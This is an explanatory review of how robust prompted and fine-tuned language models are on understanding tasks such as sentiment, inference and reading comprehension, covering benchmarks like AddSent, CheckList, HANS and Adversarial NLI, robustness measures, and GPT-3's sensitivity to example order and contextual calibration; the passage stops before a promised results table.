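# Zero-shot and few-shot robustness of language models on language understanding tasks, from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

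## What it means for a prompted language model to be robust

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing. Since 2020, people have mostly used these models by prompting them, which means describing a task in words, adding the text to be judged, and reading the answer from the model's output. Robustness is the degree to which the answers remain reliable when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't affect them, or that should affect them in a known way. Such changes include rewording the instruction, introducing a typing error, or taking the text from a different kind of source.

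The question took its present form with GPT-3, the model OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Until then, the standard method was fine-tuning, which means training a model's weights further on solved examples of one task, typically thousands or tens of thousands of them. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a handful of solved examples, with no further training. This saved a lot of labelling work, but it also made the wording of the request part of every measurement. Two people who test the same model on the same questions can get different scores because they worded their requests differently.

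### The tasks

Most of this research uses language understanding tasks, meaning questions about a given text that have a checkable answer. An item is one such question with its correct answer. Five tasks come up very often, and the items below are invented.

| Task | What the model has to do | Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Judge whether a text is favourable | "A warm, funny film that never drags." | Positive |
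| Natural language inference | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither | "Two children are asleep on the back seat." / "The car is empty." | Contradiction |
| Paraphrase | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | "How do I renew a passport?" / "What is the process for passport renewal?" | Same meaning |
| Reading comprehension | Answer a question from a passage | "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed to cars in 1998." When did cars lose access? | 1998 |
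| Named entities | Find the names in a text and sort them by type | "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891." | Person: Marie Curie; place: Paris |

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, used these five tasks and four others, with 21 public test sets in total. Many of the sets have been in use for years, including IMDB film reviews for sentiment, SNLI and MNLI for inference, MRPC and QQP for paraphrase, SQuAD for reading comprehension, and CoNLL 2003 and OntoNotes for named entities. One of the other tasks, aspect-based sentiment analysis, is closely related to sentiment analysis. A laptop review may praise the screen and criticize the battery, and the model has to identify the sentiment toward just one of them.

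When a model picks from a fixed set of labels, the score is accuracy, the share of items it gets right. Named entity recognition is usually scored with F1, because a model can miss names as well as invent them. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the model's names that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of the true names that the model found) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a text contains six names and the model returns four, three of them correct, then *P* = 0.75, *R* = 0.5 and F1 = 0.6. Reading comprehension uses both F1 over the words of the answer and a stricter score called exact match, which gives "in 1998" no credit if the answer key has "1998". A reworded instruction that leads a model to answer in fuller sentences can therefore lower its exact-match score even though it still finds the right date.

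### One review, asked in different ways

Take the sentiment item from the table. A zero-shot prompt holds an instruction and the item:

> Is this film review positive or negative? Review: A warm, funny film that never drags. Answer:

Everything in it except the review itself is the prompt template, the fixed wording and layout into which a tester drops one item after another. A few-shot prompt also holds some solved items, called examples:

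> Is this film review positive or negative? Review: Two hours I would like back. Answer: negative. Review: The cast is superb and so is the ending. Answer: positive. Review: A warm, funny film that never drags. Answer:

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, write the two forms as sums:

*Q*<sub>zero</sub> = description + question

*Q*<sub>few</sub> = description + demonstration + question

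The description is the instruction, and the demonstration is the set of examples. Other papers call each example a "shot", so a three-shot prompt contains three examples.

"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, not the model's training. Liu and colleagues also associate the term with tasks that the model was never explicitly trained on, which is harder to verify. Ye and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation doesn't list the tasks used in the supervised training of its models. A model that handles a sentiment question without any examples in the prompt may have been trained on many such questions.

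The examples in a few-shot prompt don't change the model's weights, so they affect only the request that contains them. Few-shot fine-tuning also starts from a few solved examples but trains the weights on them, producing a different model that no longer needs examples in its prompt. The new model also picks up accidental patterns in the training examples. If the negative reviews all happened to be short, it may treat shortness as a bad sign in every later review. Papers have used "few-shot learning" for both procedures, so a result reported under that name could come from either. OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning route to outside users, and from 6 January 2027 even its active self-serve customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs.

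Now suppose the instruction changes to "Did the reviewer like this film? Reply positive or negative." The review and the meaning of the request stay the same. This is **prompt variation**, and prompt sensitivity is how much answers or scores change as a result. The variation can be much smaller, such as "Sentiment:" in place of "Answer:", or a line break in place of a space. Few-shot prompts can also vary in which examples they include and in what order.

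A typing error, by contrast, changes the review itself, as in "A warm, funy film that never drags." Researchers call such a change an **input transformation** when they make it by a rule and know beforehand how it affects the correct answer. Most rules leave the answer unchanged, but some reverse it on purpose, and a model that still answers "positive" to "A cold, unfunny film that always drags" has failed because it should have changed its answer. TextFlint, a program that applies such rules automatically, offers more than 80 transformations for 12 tasks. These tests rely on each rule affecting the meaning as its author expects, which isn't guaranteed with natural language, since one mistyped letter can turn "not bad" into "now bad".

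An **adversarial change** may look just like a typo or a rewording, but someone found it by searching for changes that make a model fail. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the instruction ends in the random string "5yWbBXztUY". In another, a review has "jovial" where the original had "happy". They generate such changes using a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and then test them on the target itself. Each part of the prompt can be clean or adversarial, which makes four combinations for a zero-shot prompt and eight for a few-shot one. A score under adversarial changes is closer to worst-case performance, while a score under random typos is closer to performance in ordinary use, so the two should not be compared as though they measured the same thing.

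The last variation is **distribution shift**, a difference in source, style or topic between the data a model was trained or fine-tuned on and the data it is tested on. It can occur without anyone altering the test inputs. For example, "Quiet from start to finish, even with a full load" is praise in a washing machine review, but a model fine-tuned on film reviews learned from data in which "quiet from start to finish" could easily be a complaint.

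A shift between training and test data is easy to locate for a fine-tuned model, because the tester knows the training set. It's less clear what would count as unfamiliar to a prompted model, since its original training text came from a large part of the internet and presumably included reviews of both films and washing machines. A researcher can still control the examples in the prompt, which may all be about films when the test item is about a washing machine, and the data used to choose the template.

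### The models

Which prompts are sensible depends on how the model was trained. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, is a base model, which means OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of internet text. A base model given only a question may well continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. The early templates therefore end in a cue like "Answer:", which makes an answer the most likely continuation.

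An instruction-tuned model has had further training to do what the prompt asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote good responses to customers' prompts and ranked several model outputs for each prompt. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjusted GPT-3 to produce text that the reward model scores highly. This took less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. In January 2022 the resulting models, called InstructGPT, became the default in OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers send requests to a model. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), users could now tell the model what they wanted instead of showing it a pattern.

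A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Afridi and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for models with adjustable "thinking" effort, such as GPT-5.4. The two definitions cover mostly the same models.

| Model | Maker | Date | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | OpenAI | May 2020 | Base model |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI | January 2022 | Instruction-tuned from davinci, by supervised training |
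| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | March 2022 | Instruction-tuned from code-davinci-002, by supervised training |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | November 2022 | Successor to text-davinci-002, with reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | March 2023 | Instruction-tuned; based on text-davinci-003 and optimised for chat |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Instruction-tuned; also takes images |
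| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Instruction-tuned; also takes images and audio |
| Llama 1, 2 and 3 | Meta | 2023 to 2024 | Base models; instruction-tuned versions from Llama 2 on |
| Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 | Alibaba | 2024 to 2025 | Instruction-tuned versions; optional reasoning in Qwen 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Reasoning model |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | November 2026 | Reasoning model |
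| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | Reasoning model |

The early models in the table differ in more ways than their numbering suggests. According to Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-001 and -002 had only supervised training, on human-written responses and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Text-davinci-003 was the first of the three trained with reinforcement learning, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also notes. Unlike text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, which had been trained on billions of lines of program code as well as ordinary text. Instruction tuning is therefore only one possible reason for any difference in behaviour between those two models.

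A single name can also cover several models. Liu and colleagues list three dated versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and say that OpenAI announces some updates by email and makes others without notice. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one of them, so rewording a prompt could in principle change which model answers.

The order of the top models shifts from week to week. In mid-November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Two restrictions on Fable 5.2, described in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), matter more to testers. Users can't turn its reasoning off, so nobody can compare the same prompt with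 and without reasoning. Anthropic also tells users to leave out the temperature setting, which governs how much chance enters the choice of words. Some of the difference between two prompts' results may therefore be due to chance, and testers have to repeat each prompt to find out how much.

Many older tests can't be rerun because the models are no longer available. OpenAI withdrew davinci and the three text-davinci models in January 2024. It removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026 and will remove the remaining GPT-4o versions in January 2027. Meta and Alibaba published the weights of the Llama and Qwen models in the table, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can still test those.

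### Same score, different answers

Accuracy on a test set is an average, so it can stay the same even when a model gets different items right. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 sentiment items under two wordings of the instruction, and both score 80 each time. Model A gets the same 80 items right under both wordings. Model B gets 60 right under both, 20 only under the first wording and another 20 only under the second.

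A table of scores can't distinguish these models, even if it reports both wordings, because B's gains and losses cancel exactly. Yet B changed its answer on 40 of the 100 items. This might not matter to someone who only wants to rank models, but a company that uses B to sort customer complaints would find that a small edit to its prompt puts two in five complaints in a different category. Some measures of robustness therefore compare overall scores, while others compare individual answers.

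A model that answers every item correctly under every wording is both perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. Short of that, either property can improve without the other. For example, a model that always answers "positive" is perfectly stable under any rewording or typing error, but it scores 50%, the level of chance, on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews.

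## Changed test inputs and the measures built on them, 2017 to 2021

Before GPT-3, a researcher who wanted a model for inference or sentiment usually took BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, or a close relative such as RoBERTa, and fine-tuned it on a single dataset. The dataset's makers had collected all its items together, often from crowd workers following one set of instructions, and had set some aside for testing. Models did very well on these tests. BERT labelled about 84% of MNLI's inference items correctly, and reading comprehension models were approaching human scores.

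But items from the same workers also share those workers' habits. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) points out that in SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The pattern holds in both the training and test items, so a model that treats "cat" as a sign of non-entailment scores higher. From 2017 on, several groups altered test items or wrote new ones so that relying on such patterns would no longer raise a model's score.

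### Changes that keep the correct answer

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added one misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. Its method, AddSent, starts from the question, for example "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" It swaps names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their opposites, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It also picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park". About 50 handwritten rules then combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers fix the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer. AddSent tries each of the remaining sentences, up to five, on the model and keeps the most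 damaging one.

Under the worst-of-five rule, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. The rule helps explain the human drop, because someone who gets five tries at a question will sometimes slip on one. When Jia and Liang added a single approved sentence at random, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models averaged 46.6. The 46.6 average is the better guide to how much an irrelevant sentence hurts models, because the sentence wasn't chosen to do the most harm.

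The SQuAD models weren't sensitive enough to differences in meaning. They treated a sentence about foreign television as an answer to a question about domestic television because most of the words matched. Jia and Liang call this overstability. It is the opposite of the familiar failure in image recognition, where a model is so sensitive that invisible noise changes its answer. A test that only checks for answers that change when they shouldn't will miss overstability.

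Much of the later work looked for such flips, because they are easy to find. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted behavioural testing from software engineering into CheckList, a method and tool for writing many small tests of specific abilities. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, and compare the answers before and after, so the text needs no labels. Ribeiro and colleagues used airline tweets to test three commercial sentiment services, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the SST-2 sentiment dataset. Swapping two letters changed the answer in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the system, and replacing one place name with another changed it in 6% to 21%.

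CheckList also has minimum functionality tests, simple new items written from a template, which produced much higher failure rates. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and the three commercial services at least 90%, though RoBERTa failed only 7.2%. BERT's ordinary accuracy on SST-2 was 92.7%. Some of the other failure rates are harder to interpret, because BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on positive and negative labels only, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted their middling probabilities as "neutral". Both models failed on over 95% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", but this may be due more to the missing label than to negation.

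Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) built *TextFlint*, a toolkit for doing this kind of testing on a large scale. A quarter of its transformations are general, such as typos and back-translation, and the rest are specific to a task. They applied these to 24 datasets, which gave 6,903 altered test sets, and ran 95 models and systems on them. Nearly all did worse on the altered sets, and BERT lost more than half its accuracy on some tests of inference, named entities and aspect-based sentiment. Human raters scored each transformation for plausibility and grammar, and TextFlint uses their ratings to estimate how reliable a result is. The transformations don't depend on the model under test, so every model can be tested on the same altered items. TextFlint also includes adversarial attacks, which need the model's prediction scores.

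*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), or AdvGLUE, applies 14 such attacks to tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language understanding tasks. Crowd workers checked whether the altered items were still valid. AdvGLUE also includes existing datasets by Jia and by Nie, whose Adversarial NLI is discussed below. Models of the time did poorly on AdvGLUE.

TextFlint and AdvGLUE were built for fine-tuned models, but researchers have since used both to test GPT models. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) used 66 of TextFlint's transformations. Most of the test sets from these years are freely available online, so they are easy to reuse, but a newer model may have seen the items and their answers in its training text.

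### Changes that alter the correct answer

A model can pass typo tests while ignoring most of the text, so testers also make changes that should alter the correct answer. CheckList does this with directional tests. For instance, it replaces "England" with "Turkey" in only one of two duplicate questions about the population of England, so the pair should no longer count as duplicates. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in one of two questions, BERT still classified the pair as duplicates in 35% of cases and RoBERTa in 30%.

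It's hard to write a rule that reliably reverses an answer, since the rule nearly has to solve the task itself, so Gardner and colleagues edited test items by hand. Researchers who knew a dataset well changed its items as little as possible, usually in a way that changed the label. In one IMDb film review, they changed "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones and made a film that failed to connect with its audience into one that succeeded. The editors didn't look at a model's answers while they worked, to avoid tailoring the items to one model's quirks. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and **contrast consistency** is the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original.

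| Dataset (task) | Model | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (stance towards a claim) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (reading comprehension) | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

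The human scores help show whether the edits made the items harder, which an editor can easily do accidentally. On IMDb, people scored almost as well after the edits, so BERT's drop looks like a real weakness. On Quoref, human scores fell by nearly 7 points, so some of the model's 15-point drop presumably comes from harder items. There are no human scores for DROP, an arithmetic-heavy reading dataset that had the largest drop of the ten, from 79.9 to 54.2. Gardner and colleagues also concede that a contrast set can reveal faults but can't rule them out, since a model that passes may still fail on other edits.

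*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that targets one suspected shortcut. A model might predict that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words also occur in the first. This gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MNLI favors the shortcut, which works on 2,158 training items and fails on only 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a model could get them right with a second shortcut.

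HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each, and the second sentence follows from the first in half of them. Some templates use narrower forms of the shortcut. "The actor danced" is an unbroken run of words in "The doctor near the actor danced", and "the artist slept" is a complete clause in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", but neither follows from the longer sentence. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs where the shortcut gives the correct answer and on 4% to 16% of the others, depending on the form of the shortcut. It scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object. Its overall accuracy was 55%, barely above the 50% it would get by always answering "entailment".

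Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, so the items aren't easy, but the workers did about equally well on both halves. Linguists scored 97%. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT scored nearly 100% on HANS. This suggests that BERT had been able to learn the distinction but that MNLI rarely required it. But when the researchers left certain templates out of the extra training, BERT did well on some of them and failed on others. After training on passive sentences only in pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, it got every passive pair wrong in which the second sentence did follow.

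### Items written to defeat a particular model

All of these tests depend on somebody guessing beforehand where a model is weak. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) left the guessing to crowd workers. A worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a sentence to match, and saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model got it right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other workers then checked the sentences that had fooled the model. The researchers trained a stronger model on the collected data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

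The test items are the verified errors, so BERT, the target in round 1, scores 0% on that round by construction. A RoBERTa model trained on the same SNLI and MNLI data but never used as the target got 47.6%, compared with about 91% on MNLI, which shows that the workers had found weaknesses not limited to BERT. Even RoBERTa trained on all three rounds reached only 73.8% on the round 1 test, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3.

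Workers found the target models harder to fool after round 1, although these scores alone might suggest that the models were getting worse. In round 1, 18.3% of the sentences workers wrote caused verified model errors, compared with 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3, even though round 3 added news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages. The test got harder because each round kept only sentences that fooled a better model. Adversarial NLI scores are therefore useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of how often a model errs on ordinary text.

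### When every altered item has the same answer

HANS has equal numbers of both labels, but many automatic changes produce only one. Suppose a tester takes 100 pairs of sentences that mean the same and replaces a word in one sentence of each pair with its opposite, so that all 100 pairs now differ in meaning. Without understanding any of the sentences, a model that always answers "different" would score 0% on the original pairs and 100% on the altered ones, and a model that always answers "same" would do the reverse.

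This complicates the results of Chen and colleagues on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. They applied two of TextFlint's changes, one that alters numbers and one that swaps in antonyms. BERT scored 91% and 83% on the two sets of originals, but 0% on both altered sets. Two other fine-tuned models scored below 2% on the altered sets. The GPT models did far better, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they handle altered text better. But they also note that the antonym change moves all items from one label to the other. Under such a change, a leaning towards answering "different" would produce the same high scores. With three examples in the prompt, the old text-davinci-001 rose from 56% on one set of originals to 98% on the altered versions, and it's unlikely that the altered pairs were so much easier to understand.

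Mixing the labels in a test, or reporting results for each label separately, can reveal whether a model's score reflects a bias towards one label. Separate reporting revealed such a bias in BERT on HANS. Contrast consistency also guards against this, because a model that always answers "different" gets one half of each pair wrong and scores 0%. Two CheckList tests with opposite correct answers can serve the same purpose. RoBERTa failed every item in a test where word order makes no difference ("Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?") and every item in one where it does ("Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?"). The right answer is "duplicate" in the first test and "not duplicate" in the second, so a bias towards one label can't explain both failures.

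### Turning two scores into one number

Most papers sum up a test by comparing the score *A* on the original items with the score *B* on the altered ones. If *c* is the score that random guessing would get, three simple measures are:

drop in points = *A* − *B*

relative drop = (*A* − *B*) / *A*

share of the margin over chance retained = (*B* − *c*) / (*A* − *c*)

Chen and colleagues give scores for four fine-tuned models on MNLI before and after TextFlint adds a sentence. BERT's score fell from 84.39 to 55.32, a drop of 29.07 points and a relative drop of 34.4%. The relative drop understates the loss because MNLI has three labels, so guessing gets 33.33. If BERT had been reduced to guessing, its relative drop would have been only about 60%. BERT's margin above chance fell from 51.06 points to 21.99, so it kept 43% of that margin.

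| Model | Original | Sentence added | Drop in points | Relative drop | Margin over chance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.39 | 55.32 | 29.07 | 34.4% | 43% |
| RoBERTa | 90.61 | 70.95 | 19.66 | 21.7% | 66% |
| ALBERT | 89.45 | 79.74 | 9.71 | 10.9% | 83% |
| DeBERTa | 91.60 | 71.68 | 19.92 | 21.7% | 66% |

The last three models scored within about two points of each other on the original items. ALBERT scored lowest of the three but lost only half as much as the other two. The chance correction doesn't remove the one-label problem, because a model that always gives the same answer isn't guessing at random. It also makes little sense for F1 on named entities, where there is no obvious score for guessing.

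The measures broadly agree on these four models, but they can disagree. In the AddSent experiment, a simple logistic regression model fell from 50.4 to 23.2, while the ensemble version of ReasoNet, a much stronger neural model, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. Logistic regression lost fewer points (27.2 against 41.7), but ReasoNet lost a smaller share of its score (51.4% against 54.0%). Either could be called more robust, though ReasoNet still scored higher on the altered paragraphs. A weak model has fewer points to lose, so a small drop in points shouldn't count for much unless the original scores are similar.

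### Effective robustness

Under distribution shift, the drop has a further problem. The new test set isn't an altered copy of the old one, and it may just be harder. Models that do better on the old data also tend to do better on the new. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, deal with both points by using a measure from computer vision called **effective robustness**. It compares a model's score on the shifted data with the score that would be normal for a model of its ordinary accuracy:

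effective robustness = *B* − *f*(*A*)

Here *B* is the score on the shifted data and *f* is a curve fitted to the scores of reference models. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, no matter how far its score drops.

In an invented example, four reference models are fine-tuned on film reviews and tested on reviews of both films and washing machines. Their accuracies on films and washing machines are 80 and 60, 84 and 66, 88 and 72, and 92 and 78. The line through these points is *f*(*A*) = 1.5*A* − 60. A new model scores 82 on films and 70 on washing machines. The line predicts 63, so the model's effective robustness is +7 points. A second new model scores 90 and 79. The line predicts 75, so its effective robustness is +4 points. The first new model has higher effective robustness even though its accuracy drops more, by 12 points rather than 11.

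If the tester instead fits the line to three prompted models, with scores of 70 and 62, 76 and 67, and 82 and 72, it predicts 72 for a model with 82 on films. The first new model's effective robustness then falls from +7 to −2, although its answers are the same. A figure for effective robustness therefore means little unless the reference models are reported with it. Awadalla and colleagues use models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD as the reference, so their finding that prompted models lie above the curve means that those models score higher than the curve predicts for fine-tuned models.

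The shape of the curve also matters, especially for a model that scores higher or lower than all the reference models. The straight line above would predict 90% accuracy for a model that scores 100% on film reviews, and a negative accuracy for one that scores below 40%. Awadalla and colleagues therefore put both scores on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. On that scale, the relation between SQuAD scores and scores on other question sets is roughly linear.

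## Example order, labels and wording in the first prompted models, 2020 to 2023

GPT-3 seemed like it might avoid the shortcuts that fine-tuned models learn. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* listed "potential for robustness" among the advantages of zero-shot prompting, since a model given only an instruction has no narrow dataset whose accidental patterns it could exploit. The paper also called this setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction alone may leave the form of the answer unclear.

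### What examples added in GPT-3

OpenAI tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with several (32 for each SuperGLUE task and 50 for Adversarial NLI). SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language understanding tasks, including BoolQ, CB and RTE in the table below. The scores are for the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

| Test set | Task | Zero-shot | One example | Few-shot |
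|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 60.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| CB | Inference, three labels | 46.4 | 64.3 | 82.1 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | 63.5 | 70.4 | 72.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Reading comprehension | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| RACE-h | School reading exams, multiple choice | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | Inference, three labels | 34.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
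| SuperGLUE average | Eight tasks | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

Examples helped on most of these tasks, but by very different amounts. On BoolQ, one example accounted for 16 of the 17 points gained, which suggests that it helped mainly by showing what an answer looks like. GPT-3 kept improving with more examples on CB but barely improved on RACE-h. On SuperGLUE's separate test set, few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.8, slightly above a BERT model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples (69.0) and well below the best fine-tuned model (89.0).

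GPT-3's average gain from examples on SuperGLUE is partly an artefact of one task, WiC. In WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing would get about 50%. The published averages imply that GPT-3 scored 0% on it zero-shot, as the smaller versions did. A score that far below guessing suggests a mismatch between the model's output and the expected answers, and is weak evidence about how well the model understands word meanings. If WiC had counted as 50% instead, the zero-shot average would have been about 64.5, and the gain from examples about 9 points rather than 15.

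With 32 examples the format problem went away, but GPT-3 still got only 49.4% on WiC's test items. OpenAI tried several other phrasings, and none worked well. Adversarial NLI was just as difficult. Few-shot GPT-3 got 36.8% on round 1, where guessing gets 33% and the best fine-tuned model got 73.8%. Examples lifted it clearly above chance only on round 3, where it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned model. Crowd workers had written these items to fool BERT and RoBERTa, so the test's design did not guarantee that GPT-3 would score low. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, which would also explain its modest scores on RTE.

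### The same examples in a different order

OpenAI chose its examples at random and reported one score per setting. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) examined how much that score depended on which examples were chosen. They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, half positive and half negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and tested each set in all 24 possible orders.

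Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With just two examples, a negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5%, and reversing them gave 51.3%. The order often mattered as much as the choice of examples. Zhao and colleagues also wrote 14 more templates for SST-2. Some had higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy varied widely with the examples under all of them.

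Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested example order on eleven classification tasks with four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. They found no good order that a user could simply adopt. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, the rankings had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Adding examples raised accuracy, but much of the variation between orders remained.

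Results varied less with the larger model on easy tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and 0.6 for the version with 175 billion. But the larger version still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points on Subj, where the model has to separate subjective from objective sentences, and 5.1 on CB. Its figures are less certain because Lu and colleagues ran it on only two sets of examples and 12 orders to limit the cost. For comparison, they cite a standard deviation of under one point for ordinary fine-tuning when only the random starting point changes.

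Some evidence suggests that example order does not always matter. Lu and colleagues discuss an earlier paper, *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, which searched a full training set for the examples most similar to each test item and found that their order then made little difference. Both results may hold, since four random examples give the model much less information about a given item than a set of close matches does. But finding close matches requires a large labelled dataset, which few-shot prompting was supposed to make unnecessary.

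### Three biases behind the swings

A base model classifies a review by assigning a probability to each label word, here "Positive" and "Negative", as the next word after the prompt. Anything that makes one of those words more likely in general also shifts the answers toward that label. Zhao and colleagues identified three such influences.

**Majority label bias** is a tendency to repeat the most common label among the examples. It explains why models were sometimes less accurate with one example than with none. On DBPedia, where the model sorts texts into 14 topics, the smaller GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's topic.

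**Recency bias** is a model's tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. The bias also appeared in a factual recall test with four examples. The model gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth's 16.1 points too often.

**Common token bias** is a model's tendency to favor tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared often in its training text. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias can occur without examples in the prompt, so it affects zero-shot prompts too.

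Lu and colleagues compared all six ways of arranging two positive and two negative labels and found no arrangement that worked well across models. This is evidence against relying on the rule that recency bias suggests, which is to avoid ending on two examples with the same label. Zhao and colleagues had measured the effect of each arrangement on one model, the smaller GPT-3, so the two findings don't conflict outright. Recency bias seems to be real, but its size and even its direction may differ from model to model.

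### Contextual calibration

If a prompt pushes all answers towards one label, a user can measure this bias and correct for it. Zhao and colleagues do this by replacing the test item with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels equal probability, but with one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%.

Contextual calibration divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty one, and the label with the highest result becomes the answer:

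calibrated score of a label = *p*(label, given the item) / *p*(label, given "N/A")

Suppose the same prompt gives the following probabilities for two reviews. The reviews' figures are invented.

| Input | Positive | Negative | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 | |
| Review 1, as the model gives it | 0.55 | 0.45 | Positive |
| Review 1, calibrated | 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 | 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 | Negative |
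| Review 2, as the model gives it | 0.70 | 0.30 | Positive |
| Review 2, calibrated | 0.70 / 0.618 = 1.13 | 0.30 / 0.382 = 0.79 | Positive |

Review 1 changes from positive to negative because its 55% is below the 61.8% that this prompt gives "Positive" when the input is "N/A". With two labels, the procedure just moves the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. The right threshold depends on the prompt, so the user has to repeat the "N/A" step whenever the template or examples change. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs instead of using only "N/A".

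The method needs no labelled data and often helped a great deal. These results are for the largest GPT-3 with four examples. Each score is an average over five sets of examples, followed by the standard deviation.

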